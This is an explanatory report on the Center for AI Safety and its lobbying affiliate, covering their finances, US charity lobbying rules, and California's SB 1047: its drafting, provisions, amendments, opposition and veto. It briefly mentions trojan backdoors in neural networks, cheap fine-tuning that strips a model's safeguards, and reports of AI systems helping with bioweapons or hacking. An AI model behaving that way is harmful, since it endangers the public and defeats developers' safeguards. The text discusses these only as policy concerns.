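# The CAIS Action Fund and the tie between the Center for AI Safety's research and its politics

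## What are the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund, and what may each do in politics?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, or the Center) is a San Francisco charity that researches the large-scale risks of artificial intelligence and supports others who do. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the Action Fund) is a second nonprofit corporation that exists mainly to lobby. Its president is the Center's co-founder. There are two organizations because American tax law treats charities and advocacy groups differently. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can offer its donors a tax deduction, but it must limit its lobbying to a small amount and stay out of elections. An advocacy group under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. Organizations that want both advantages set up one body of each kind, as the American Civil Liberties Union and the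 Sierra Club did decades ago.

### The Center

Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center in 2022, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Center for AI Safety*. Hendrycks had previously done machine-learning research at the University of California, Berkeley, where he earned his doctorate. The Center's first tax return, summarised in Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, covers April to December 2022. In those months the Center had five employees, spent $816,760 and received more than $6.6 million in donations. The money paid for a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, which drew over 140 papers, and for a contest in detecting "trojans", hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a neural network. The Center also started a fellowship for philosophers to work on AI safety.

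Lending hardware soon became one of the Center's main services to outside researchers. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system, counted in arithmetic operations. An AI chip is a processor designed to do the many parallel multiplications this requires. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance of its day, and few university groups can afford the compute to study such models closely. The Center therefore lends out a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100s, a widely used AI chip, free of charge. In 2023 the cluster served over 200 researchers on 63 projects, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, and 36 papers from the programme were published or under review. Seven in ten of the users who answered a survey said their projects would have been impossible in the same form without it. People tend to give favourable answers to an organization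 that lends them free equipment, but the number of projects alone makes the cluster substantial academic infrastructure.

The Center's home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, lists three tasks: safety research, building up the field of safety researchers, and "advocating for safety standards". The charity kept some of its advocacy when it gave the rest to the Action Fund. Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a breakdown of the charity's reported pay, lists a policy lead at $213,000 in 2024, the second-highest salary after the executive director's $321,000. The charity also campaigns in public, most famously with its one-sentence statement of May 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI.

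By 2024 the Center was taking in $10.2 million a year and spending about $7.2 million, according to Impala. Its largest donor, Good Ventures, gave $9.2 million of the $13.0 million in grants that Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* traces through tax filings for 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation was the second-largest donor, at $2.5 million, but it manages charitable accounts for other people, so its grants can't be traced to the original donors by its name alone. OpenAI's foundation gave $333,333 in 2024, although OpenAI is a leading developer of the frontier models that the Center wants regulated.

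Hendrycks now runs the Center with Devin Kim, an engineer from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, who took the Center's new post of president in June 2026. Kim is responsible for the research mission, strategy and relations with policymakers. The announcement, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), lists Hendrycks as executive director. Hendrycks has also been president of the Action Fund since its first year. He became xAI's safety adviser in 2023, for a symbolic salary of one dollar and no equity, according to *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), his contributor page at the Singapore Conference on AI.

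In the same announcement, the Center said it had founded the Frontier Security Institute in Washington, led by Isaac Harris, a former naval officer who had advised the Secretary of Defense on China and technology security. The institute is meant to explain frontier AI to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. The Center calls it the "Frontier Security Institute at CAIS", which suggests that it is part of the charity. If it legally is, any lobbying it does counts against the charity's limit, not the Action Fund's.

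### The Action Fund

The Action Fund dates from July 2023. According to InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognised it as a 501(c)(4) that September. In the same month, it registered as a federal lobbying organisation and hired Varun Krovi, a former congressional chief of staff, as executive director. In *Action Fund Team*, the organisation credits Krovi with a key role in the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip manufacturing in the United States, and in a risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He is the only person listed on that page.

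The Action Fund states on its tax returns that its purpose is to promote federal and state policies "that reduce societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence", which is close to the Center's mission. On its website, it instead emphasizes working to "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and guard against threats to national security. It lists four priorities there: American chip manufacturing, compute security, preventing malicious use, and American leadership in international cooperation on safe AI. The two descriptions are compatible, but the second is aimed at an audience that cares about China and might not respond to talk of "societal-scale risks".

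American nonprofits report their finances each year on a public return, the Form 990. The figures below come from two sites that republish tax data, Intellispect (*Center For Ai Safety Action Fund Inc*) for 2023 and Siviq for 2024.

| Action Fund | 2023 (from July) | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
| Spending | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
| of which pay and benefits | $106,636 | $570,202 |
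| of which outside lobbyists | $0 | $501,237 |
| of which lawyers | $16,415 | $476,914 |
| of which other outside services | $0 | $765,098 |
| Net assets at year's end | $579,731 | $1,762,122 |
| Employees | 2 | 4 |

Spending rose seventeenfold, though the first column covers less than half a year, when the Action Fund was still applying for its tax status. Nearly three quarters of the 2024 total went to outside lobbyists, lawyers and other contractors, and less than a quarter to staff. The Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, that year, and the accounts look like those of a small office that hired contractors to campaign for the bill. The $501,237 understates the lobbying, since that line of the form covers only fees to outsiders and leaves out work by the Action Fund's own people. Krovi received $293,975 in pay and benefits, and Nathan Calvin, the senior policy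 counsel, received $132,280. Hendrycks worked five hours a week without pay.

Krovi signed the 2024 return in November 2025. With the usual extension, neither organization has to file for 2025 until mid-November 2026, so 2024 is the most recent year for which the two can be compared.

### How much a charity may lobby

Congress has never forbidden charities to lobby, but under the basic rule lobbying may not make up a "substantial part" of what a charity does. No statute defines that phrase numerically. One federal appeals court held in 1955, in *Seasongood v. Commissioner*, that less than five per cent of an organisation's time and effort was not substantial. Another, in *Christian Echoes National Ministry v. United States* (1972), rejected a percentage test and considered the organisation's activities as a whole. Under the "substantial part" test, the IRS can weigh volunteers' unpaid time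 as well as money, and a charity that lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption.

Since 1976, charities other than churches have been able to avoid this uncertainty by filing a short form under section 501(h) and choosing a test based only on spending. The test limits lobbying to a sliding share of what the charity spends on its exempt purposes in the year: 20 per cent of the first $500,000, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the $500,000 after that, and 5 per cent of everything above $1.5 million. The limit cannot exceed $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. No more than a quarter of the limit may go to grassroots lobbying. The table shows the limits for a charity that spends $10 million and for one that spends $7.2 million, roughly the Center's size in 2024.

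| Part of yearly spending | Rate | $10 million charity | $7.2 million charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Remainder | 5% | $425,000 | $285,000 |
| Lobbying ceiling | | $650,000 | $510,000 |
| Grassroots ceiling | 25% of the above | $162,500 | $127,500 |

A charity that exceeds either ceiling pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess. It loses its exemption only if it exceeds a ceiling by more than 50 per cent over a four-year period.

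Under these rules, direct lobbying means telling a legislator or a legislator's staff what one thinks of specific legislation. If Hendrycks, acting for the Center, wrote to a senator to urge a vote for a particular bill, the cost would count as direct lobbying. Grassroots lobbying means sending the public a message that refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it and urges people to act, for instance by calling their representative. An advertisement about the dangers of AI that mentions no legislation is neither kind of lobbying. Trying to persuade a regulator or the White House about a rule that the executive branch can make by itself does not count either, because the tax code's limits concern legislation. The Center may therefore spend without limit on much of what an ordinary person would call politics.

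Schedule C of a charity's Form 990 shows whether it has made the 501(h) election, but Cause IQ's and Lucido's summaries of the Center's returns omit that schedule, so it is unclear which of the two tests applies to the Center. If the Center had made the election, the formula would have let it spend about $510,000 on lobbying in 2024. The Action Fund paid almost exactly that much to outside lobbyists alone. Having a second corporation let the two bodies lobby at least as much as the charity could have alone, and left the charity's own allowance free for other uses.

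### What an advocacy group may do, and what the two may share

A 501(c)(4) may lobby as its only activity, provided the lobbying serves its social-welfare purpose. It may also take part in election campaigns as long as this is not its primary activity, whereas a charity may not support or oppose any candidate. The Action Fund reported no campaign activity for 2024.

The two bodies also face different rules on disclosing donors. A charity like the Center must give the IRS the names of its larger donors, but the public copy of its return omits them. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) like the Action Fund has not had to give the IRS those names, though it must keep them on file. Siviq's copy of the Action Fund's return has the word "RESTRICTED" in every donor field, including names and amounts. The public knows about the Center's large donors mostly because foundations must list their grants on their own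 returns. An individual who gives to the Action Fund files no such list, and the Action Fund's return does not name the sources of the $3.5 million it raised in 2024.

The Supreme Court approved the two-body arrangement in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983). A charity had argued that the lobbying limit violated its freedom of speech. The Court disagreed because Congress had only declined to subsidise lobbying with deductible gifts, and the charity could still lobby through a 501(c)(4) affiliate. The government requires the two bodies to incorporate separately and keep records showing that deductible gifts do not pay for the affiliate's lobbying.

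Within that condition, the two may share directors and an office and use similar names. An employee can work for both if timesheets track the hours and each body pays its share. When the charity supplies staff time, rooms or a mailing list, it should charge its affiliate what they are worth. It may also give the affiliate a grant for research or education, on terms that prevent the money from being spent on lobbying. If a charity under the 501(h) rules makes a grant without such terms, the grant counts as the charity's own lobbying, up to the amount the affiliate spends on lobbying.

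The returns show plenty of overlap between the Center and the Action Fund. Bri Treece, the Center's chief operating officer, was also the Action Fund's secretary in 2023, and the Action Fund gave the Center's website as its own. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* lists the Action Fund's early address as the tenth floor of 505 Montgomery Street, where the Center also had its office. The Action Fund reported no spending on premises in 2023 and $17,540 in 2024. In 2024 it also reported $98,798 in donated services or facilities from an unnamed donor. That donor may have been the Center, but free work by a law firm would appear on the same line.

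Nonprofits use Schedule R of the form to list their dealings with related organisations, such as grants, rent, shared employees and mailing lists. The Action Fund filed no Schedule R for 2024 because it answered "no" to the question of whether it was related to any other entity. The answer is odd, since most people would call the Action Fund and the Center sister organisations, but it is defensible. For this purpose, one nonprofit controls another if its own directors, officers, employees or agents make up more than half of the other's directors, or if it can replace a majority of them. The Action Fund reported two voting directors at the end of 2024, so one director with ties to the Center would not be a majority.

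A second answer on the form, that one of the Action Fund's two directors was independent, depends on the first. That director must have been Hendrycks, because the only other people listed, Krovi and Calvin, drew salaries, which rules them out. A director cannot be called independent on the form if he draws a salary from a related organisation, and the Center paid Hendrycks, its executive director, $321,000 that year. He counts as independent only because the Action Fund does not count the Center as related to it. Because of these answers, an outsider cannot tell from the Action Fund's return what it paid the Center for, or what it received from the Center free. They are not evidence that charitable money paid for lobbying.

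The Center's research is the easiest thing for the two groups to share. Once the Center has published a study, the Action Fund can take it to every office in Congress without paying for it. A charity's "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research" does not count as lobbying, even when it reaches a firm conclusion about a bill, if it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to form their own opinion and does not directly urge them to contact a legislator. For charities under the 501(h) rules, the cost of a study can still be counted as grassroots lobbying if someone later sends the study to the public with a call to action, but only if the charity's primary purpose in preparing it was to use it for lobbying. That purpose is hard for outsiders to prove.

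## What would SB 1047 have required, and what was the Action Fund's part in it?

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for the ability to cause disasters, publish a safety plan, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable damage. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024 with the Action Fund as one of three sponsors. The Legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

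### The sponsor's part

In California's legislature, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that backs it from the start and campaigns for it. The member who introduces the bill, who would be called its sponsor in Congress, is called its author. Sponsors often bring the legislator the idea for a bill, and sometimes a first draft. They find witnesses for hearings, gather letters of support, pay lobbyists and help the author's staff bargain with opponents, but the author decides which compromises to accept. Being listed as a sponsor is therefore good evidence that an organisation worked for a bill, but it doesn't reliably show how much of the bill the organisation wrote.

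Senator Scott Wiener announced his plans before the Action Fund publicly joined him. In September 2023 he unveiled SB 294, an "intent bill", which announces what the Legislature means to do and invites comment before the full text exists. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, already outlined most of the later bill. Developers would test models above a certain compute threshold for dangers and disclose their safety plans to the state, and they would be liable for foreseeable harm. Cloud companies would check the identity of customers who rented enough compute to train a frontier model, and California would build a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

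The announcement names only one organisation as a consultant on SB 294, the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano. It doesn't mention the Center for AI Safety or the Action Fund. This is weak evidence that they had no part, since the Action Fund was about two months old and Wiener said he had consulted many experts. But the outline was public five months before the Action Fund's name appeared on a bill.

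Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*, lists three sponsors: the Action Fund; Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI; and Economic Security California, which campaigns on economic inequality and corporate power. Committee staff listed the same three in April and June, as did Wiener's office after the Assembly vote in August.

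Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, spoke for it in February and August. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* is the best evidence of how close the Action Fund was to the drafting. In it, he explains nineteen changes to the bill, many in detail, and says the full text will be updated "in the coming days". The amended text appeared on 19 August, according to the dates in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). Calvin therefore knew what the amendments contained before the public could read them. This proves he had access to the drafting, but not that he or his colleagues wrote any particular clause.

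People who say the sponsors wrote some of the bill cite no drafts or letters. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that it "owes much of its specifics and support" to the three sponsors. He also quoted a press report that Wiener had attended San Francisco salons where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI. PetaPixel's *Controversial California Senate Bill Aims to Curtail AI's Greatest Dangers* (2024) states that Wiener crafted the bill with input from the Center. Both accounts of the sponsors' role are plausible, given what sponsors usually do and how much Calvin knew in August. How much of the wording the Action Fund supplied is still unknown. The bill's best-known number, the threshold of 10^26 operations, matched a reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

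Alexander and PetaPixel both name the Center, while the official papers name the Action Fund, and the two organisations did little to keep the public from confusing them. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quoted Calvin for the Action Fund and Dan Hendrycks as executive director of the Center. Hendrycks was also president of the Action Fund and could just as well have spoken in that role. His comment welcomed the vote but contained no call to action, so it would not have counted as grassroots lobbying.

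The Center's earlier campaigning also helped the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, quoted the Center's one-sentence statement on extinction in full and listed its eminent signatories as a reason to take the danger seriously. The statement was famous by then, and the committee's staff did not need the Action Fund to find it. Still, a charity's statement had become part of the official case for a bill that its sister organisation sponsored.

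The three sponsors seem to have addressed different audiences. Economic Security California Action's *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024) presented SB 1047 mainly as a way to give researchers and small companies computing power, and put the safety rules further down. Encode Justice spoke about future generations and the value of "youth input". The Action Fund explained the technical and legal points, at least in August. This suggests that the sponsors divided the work, but each group may simply have talked about what it cared about.

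The committee analyses don't show who testified for the sponsors, because staff write them before the hearings. The lobbying costs for SB 1047 are also hard to isolate. Organisations that lobby in Sacramento report their payments to the state and list the bills concerned, but a filing that covers several bills doesn't show what each one cost. California Target Book, which tracks the filings, divides such payments evenly among the bills, so any figure for SB 1047 calculated this way is an estimate. The roughly $500,000 that the Action Fund paid outside lobbyists in 2024 covers Washington as well as Sacramento, so it is only an upper limit on what those lobbyists received for SB 1047 that year.

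### Which models and which harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final (enrolled) version sent to the governor, applied only to "covered models". Until 2027, a new model would count as one if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, at average cloud prices when training began. When Wiener introduced the bill, he believed that the largest existing models had used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

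The bill had a separate test for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the computing cost more than $10 million. Unless it met both conditions, it would have had no developer's duties. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds for both training and fine-tuning every year, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

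The bill's drafting is weakest on altered copies. A developer's duties would have extended to "covered model derivatives", such as exact copies of its model and copies combined with other software. Under the enrolled text, copies fine-tuned with 3 × 10^25 operations or fewer also counted, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy that someone fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its safeguards. The June version had no dollar figure there, so the gap looks like a mistake made when the drafters added the $10 million threshold. Even with this gap, the original developer would have had to assess the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning, and a court could still have found that the original model helped to cause the harm.

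The harms in question were very large. "Critical harm" meant one of the following, if a covered model or a derivative caused it or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious enough crime if a person did it, meaning one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
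- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the developer's model did not materially contribute. Biased hiring software, job losses and ordinary fraud were far outside its scope.

Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" against these harms, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation, which is the usual standard in negligence law. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the plans of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. A careful company could therefore have complied with the law even if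 its model contributed to a disaster. Because a developer's plan would have been compared with its competitors' plans, the industry's own practices would have helped set the standard.

The bill would also have given the state new duties. By January 2027, the existing Government Operations Agency would have set the compute thresholds, written binding rules for auditors and issued safety guidance. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity, AI safety and open-source software, would have had to approve the agency's rules. A consortium would have drawn up a plan for CalCompute, to be housed at the University of California if possible. CalCompute, which Economic Security California Action had put in its headline, was the part of the bill least certain to happen, because that section would have taken effect only if a later budget funded it.

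### A model that costs $150 million

Suppose a company starts training a model in 2026, using 2 × 10^26 operations and computing that costs $150 million at cloud prices. SB 1047 would have covered the model. It uses twice the required number of operations, and its cost exceeds the $100 million threshold, even after inflation raises that threshold by a few per cent.

Before training starts, the company must protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-funded hackers. It must be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which means stopping the training and every copy of the model that it controls, but not copies that other people have downloaded. The company must also write a safety and security protocol setting out its protections, how it will test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. Senior staff must make sure employees follow the protocol. The company must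 publish a version without trade secrets or dangerous details, and California's Attorney General can demand the full one.

Once the model is trained, the company must assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm. The company must also record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, install safeguards, and take reasonable care that people can trace the model's actions back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains, the company may not release the model or use it internally, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. These duties therefore apply before the company's engineers can use the model to write its other software, even if no customer has access to it.

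The chief technology officer or someone more senior must send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of the first such use or release, and the company must submit a new one every year. An independent auditor also checks the company every year. The company must tell the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of any incident that demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm, such as theft of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) or behaviour that no user asked for.

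The company may not stop employees from reporting to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so, if they have reasonable cause to believe that it is breaking these rules or that one of its models poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if that model is too small to be covered. Contractors and unpaid advisers who work on such risks count as employees here.

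If the company rents its computing power, the cloud provider must identify the customer, ask whether the customer means to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut the customer's work down. These duties apply to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would need about 23 days at full theoretical speed to train the model in this example.

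If the company were careless and people got hurt, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation ($15 million for this model) and up to 30 per cent for each later one ($45 million). The text doesn't explain how to count violations when a single episode breaches several duties, so a court would have had to decide.

These penalties would have been available only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A company that reported an incident late would have faced no civil penalty if nobody was in danger. But a company could have lost more than $45 million, because the Attorney General could also have sued for damages, punitive damages and legal costs. In a disaster, the damages would have been a greater threat than the penalties, since a $15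 million penalty is only 3 per cent of $500 million, the smallest amount of damage that the bill treated as critical harm in a cyberattack.

The example also shows how much coverage depended on the price of computing. At this model's price per operation, another company could spend up to $22.5 million fine-tuning it before reaching 3 × 10^25 operations and becoming a developer itself. If cloud prices fell by a third, an identical training run would cost $100 million and the model would no longer be covered, although it would be just as dangerous.

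### How the bill changed, and who asked

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times. The version of 20 March 2024, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, centred on a "positive safety determination". Before training a model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. A developer that could do so would have been exempt from most of the duties, while any other would have had to put safeguards in place before training. The determination also appears in *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, an early summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

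The table compares the March version with the enrolled one.

| Subject | March 2024 | Enrolled text | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance on benchmarks | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Business groups and Senate Judiciary staff had called the benchmark test unclear |
| Exemption for models judged safe | Yes, after a positive safety determination | None | Assembly privacy committee, June |
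| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing agency and a nine-member board | Board from the Assembly privacy committee; division cut in August after complaints about overhead |
| Certification | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no new criminal liability | August amendments |
| Outside audits | No yearly requirement | Yearly from 2026 | Assembly privacy committee, which had set 2028 |
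| Civil penalty | Up to 10%, then 30%, of development cost without labour | Up to 10%, then 30%, of training compute; only after harm or imminent risk | Limit to harm added in August, after complaints about premature enforcement |
| Fine-tuning by others | No cost threshold | Duties only from 3 × 10^25 operations and above $10 million | Changes for open-source developers |
| Prices for models and computing | Uniform public price list | Dropped | Start-ups and larger companies |
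| CalCompute | Department of Technology | University of California, if possible | Promise by Wiener to the Assembly privacy committee |

In *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that its amendments removed what was left of the exemption, called the "limited duty exemption" by June. This made the bill stricter, because a developer could no longer avoid the other duties by judging in advance that its own model was safe. The committee also stressed that only a new law could change the $100 million threshold, which was meant to reassure smaller companies.

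The August amendments were mostly concessions to industry. They replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", a standard courts already knew. They also required developers to record specific tests before release instead of before training, because developers could not always know in advance which tests they would need. Press reports gave much of the credit to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as in Crouse's (2024) headline, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, quoted Wiener as saying that he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". Neither his statement nor Calvin's overview, which refers only to "stakeholders", shows which changes Anthropic had asked for.

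Anthropic told Newsom in a letter that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms, Fortune (2024) reported, but the company still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting requirements. The Los Angeles Times made Anthropic's position sound firmer than it was by counting the company among the bill's supporters in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

The August changes seriously weakened the bill as a way to prevent disasters. They removed the fine for a company whose safety practices were bad but had not yet endangered anyone, along with the specialist agency that might have noticed those practices. A critic on Tech Policy Press went further, arguing that the changes had effectively erased the bill's enforcement because the Attorney General could no longer sue before a model caused harm. In fact, the Attorney General could still seek penalties for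 an imminent threat, and the clause allowing injunctions, which are court orders to stop or correct a violation, required neither an imminent threat nor actual harm. But as Calvin pointed out, California courts grant injunctions only against a threat of irreparable injury, so they would have been hard to win.

Other late changes strengthened the bill. Developers would have had to publish redacted versions of their safety plans and audit reports, instead of only sending them to the Frontier Model Division. The first yearly audits would also have come two years earlier. On 14 August, PetaPixel still gave the date as 2028, and Calvin's overview does not mention the change.

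Calvin presented the August package as the result of "productive conversations" with industry, academics and open-source developers, so the Action Fund defended the concessions in public. There is no record of whether it had privately urged Wiener to make them or argued against them.

The Senate had first passed the bill in May, by 32 votes to 1. According to the legislative history on FastDemocracy, the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved it by 11 to 3 on 15 August and the full Assembly by 48 to 16 on 28 August. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day, by 30 to 9. The Los Angeles Times reported the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, and Wiener's office reported it as 49 to 15. These figures probably differ because Assembly members may add or change their votes later the same day if the outcome stays the same. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, his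 office gave the final Senate vote as 29 to 9. By either count, opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine since May, although Wiener had spent much of the summer making concessions.

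## Why was SB 1047 opposed and vetoed, and what followed?

Wiener's concessions won Anthropic's cautious approval, but OpenAI and several of California's Democrats in Congress still opposed the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, for reasons that differed from theirs in important ways. Exactly a year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans but adds no new liability for disasters.

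### Liability for other people's misuse

Several companies objected that they would be held responsible for what other people did with their models. Meta, whose Llama models anyone can download and adapt, told Wiener that the bill placed "disproportionate obligations on model developers", Government Technology reported. Start-ups argued in a letter, described in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, that developers have little or no control over a model once somebody has downloaded it.

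Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund replied that what the bill asked of companies like Meta was "incredibly fair and reasonable". Anthropic (2024) gave a fuller answer when it wrote to the Assembly in July, although it did not support the bill at the time. It wrote that courts rightly don't blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer had no realistic way to prevent it. Anthropic argued that AI developers can train their models to refuse, and therefore have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them.

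This is convincing for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut customers off. It is less convincing for a model that people download, because they can retrain it to stop refusing. The bill's "reasonable care" standard would have protected a careful developer in either case. But the bill voided contracts that shifted this liability to users, so Meta could not have protected itself through Llama's licence terms.

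Anthropic wanted the state to rely mostly on liability after a disaster. Companies would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not prescribe its contents, and before any harm occurred the state would mainly punish dishonesty about the plan. If a poor plan then contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. The weakness of this approach is that a company can't lose more than it owns, so once the likely damages exceed that amount, larger damages give it no further reason to be careful.

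In August, legislators granted several of Anthropic's requests, including removing the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and the price rules. They kept the identity checks by cloud companies, the protection for contractors who report dangers, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. In its second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called the result "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said it was "not certain" that the benefits outweighed the costs.

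### Open models

When a developer releases an "open-weight" model, anyone can download the weights and run or modify the model without the developer's permission. Many start-ups and university researchers depend on such models because they cannot afford to train their own. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, predicted that developers would stop releasing these models if the developers could be held liable for misuse. In her letter to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she also cited a July 2024 federal report that advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them yet.

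Lofgren was wrong about an important detail of the bill, whose shutdown rule covered only the copies of a model that its developer controlled. She wrote that the bill would require a "kill switch" that let the developer turn off a model at any time, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on such a model. But a start-up that had downloaded a model could have kept running it, and one that rented access from the developer already risked losing it.

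The worry about liability was better founded. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or distribute open software, told Wiener that they supported responsible development but that the bill needed work to avoid harming the open-source community. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, said the bill might protect big technology companies at the expense of universities and small firms. Bloomberg Law noted that her institute receives money from Google and IBM, but those are big companies too, so the funding doesn't obviously explain her view.

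Wiener told an audience at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, "I support open source", according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's three sponsors, pointed out in *Setting the Record Straight* that anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would take over responsibility for its safety.

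That deals with expensive modifications, but removing a model's safeguards can be cheap. Before release, a developer would have had to consider what people could do with its model after modifying it. If the model could help someone build a biological weapon once its safeguards were gone, the developer might not have been able to publish the weights legally. Supporters of the bill would call this its purpose. A developer whose model had no such abilities would have had to pay for tests, audits and paperwork, but could still have released it. How much the bill would have harmed open models therefore depends largely on how soon dangerous ones are developed.

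In a later letter to the Assembly's speaker, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, added that a California law could not stop someone from releasing a modified model in another state, from which Californians could download it (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). The bill's supporters stressed that it applied to every developer doing business in California, wherever the developer was based. The bill would therefore have covered Meta, but probably not an anonymous group abroad that modified one of Meta's models.

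### How much evidence is enough?

Lofgren found "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties, but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation. She thought the science of testing was too young to support a law. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Meta's related complaint that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist".

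Gandhi answered that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published guidance in July 2024, and that the bill did not require developers to follow it. He was right about the bill, which told developers only to "consider" such guidance, but the July document was still a draft, and there was no agreed test for whether a model could cause a disaster. He also cited warning signs of mass casualties, though no actual cases: reports that existing systems had given practical help with acquiring biological weapons, and a study in which researchers turned GPT-4 into a rudimentary hacking tool.

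The bill's best-known scientific supporters relied more on a forecast. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, wrote to Newsom with the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they argued that catastrophic risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify safety tests and could emerge within years. They called the bill "the bare minimum" because it required no licence and let companies assess their own models. Anthropic similarly forecast that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years.

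Bengio and colleagues also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. That does not follow, because a company that expects no disaster still has to pay for the audits. But their main argument does not depend on this point. A law that waited for proof of mass casualties would come too late for the first victims, so legislators had to judge the risk from early signs. The harder question was whether those signs justified the bill's particular duties.

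Lofgren and Eshoo suggested controlling the physical tools needed to make weapons instead. That might work well for pathogens and nuclear material, including against people who used no AI, but it would do little about cyberattacks, which need only a computer.

### Sacramento or Washington

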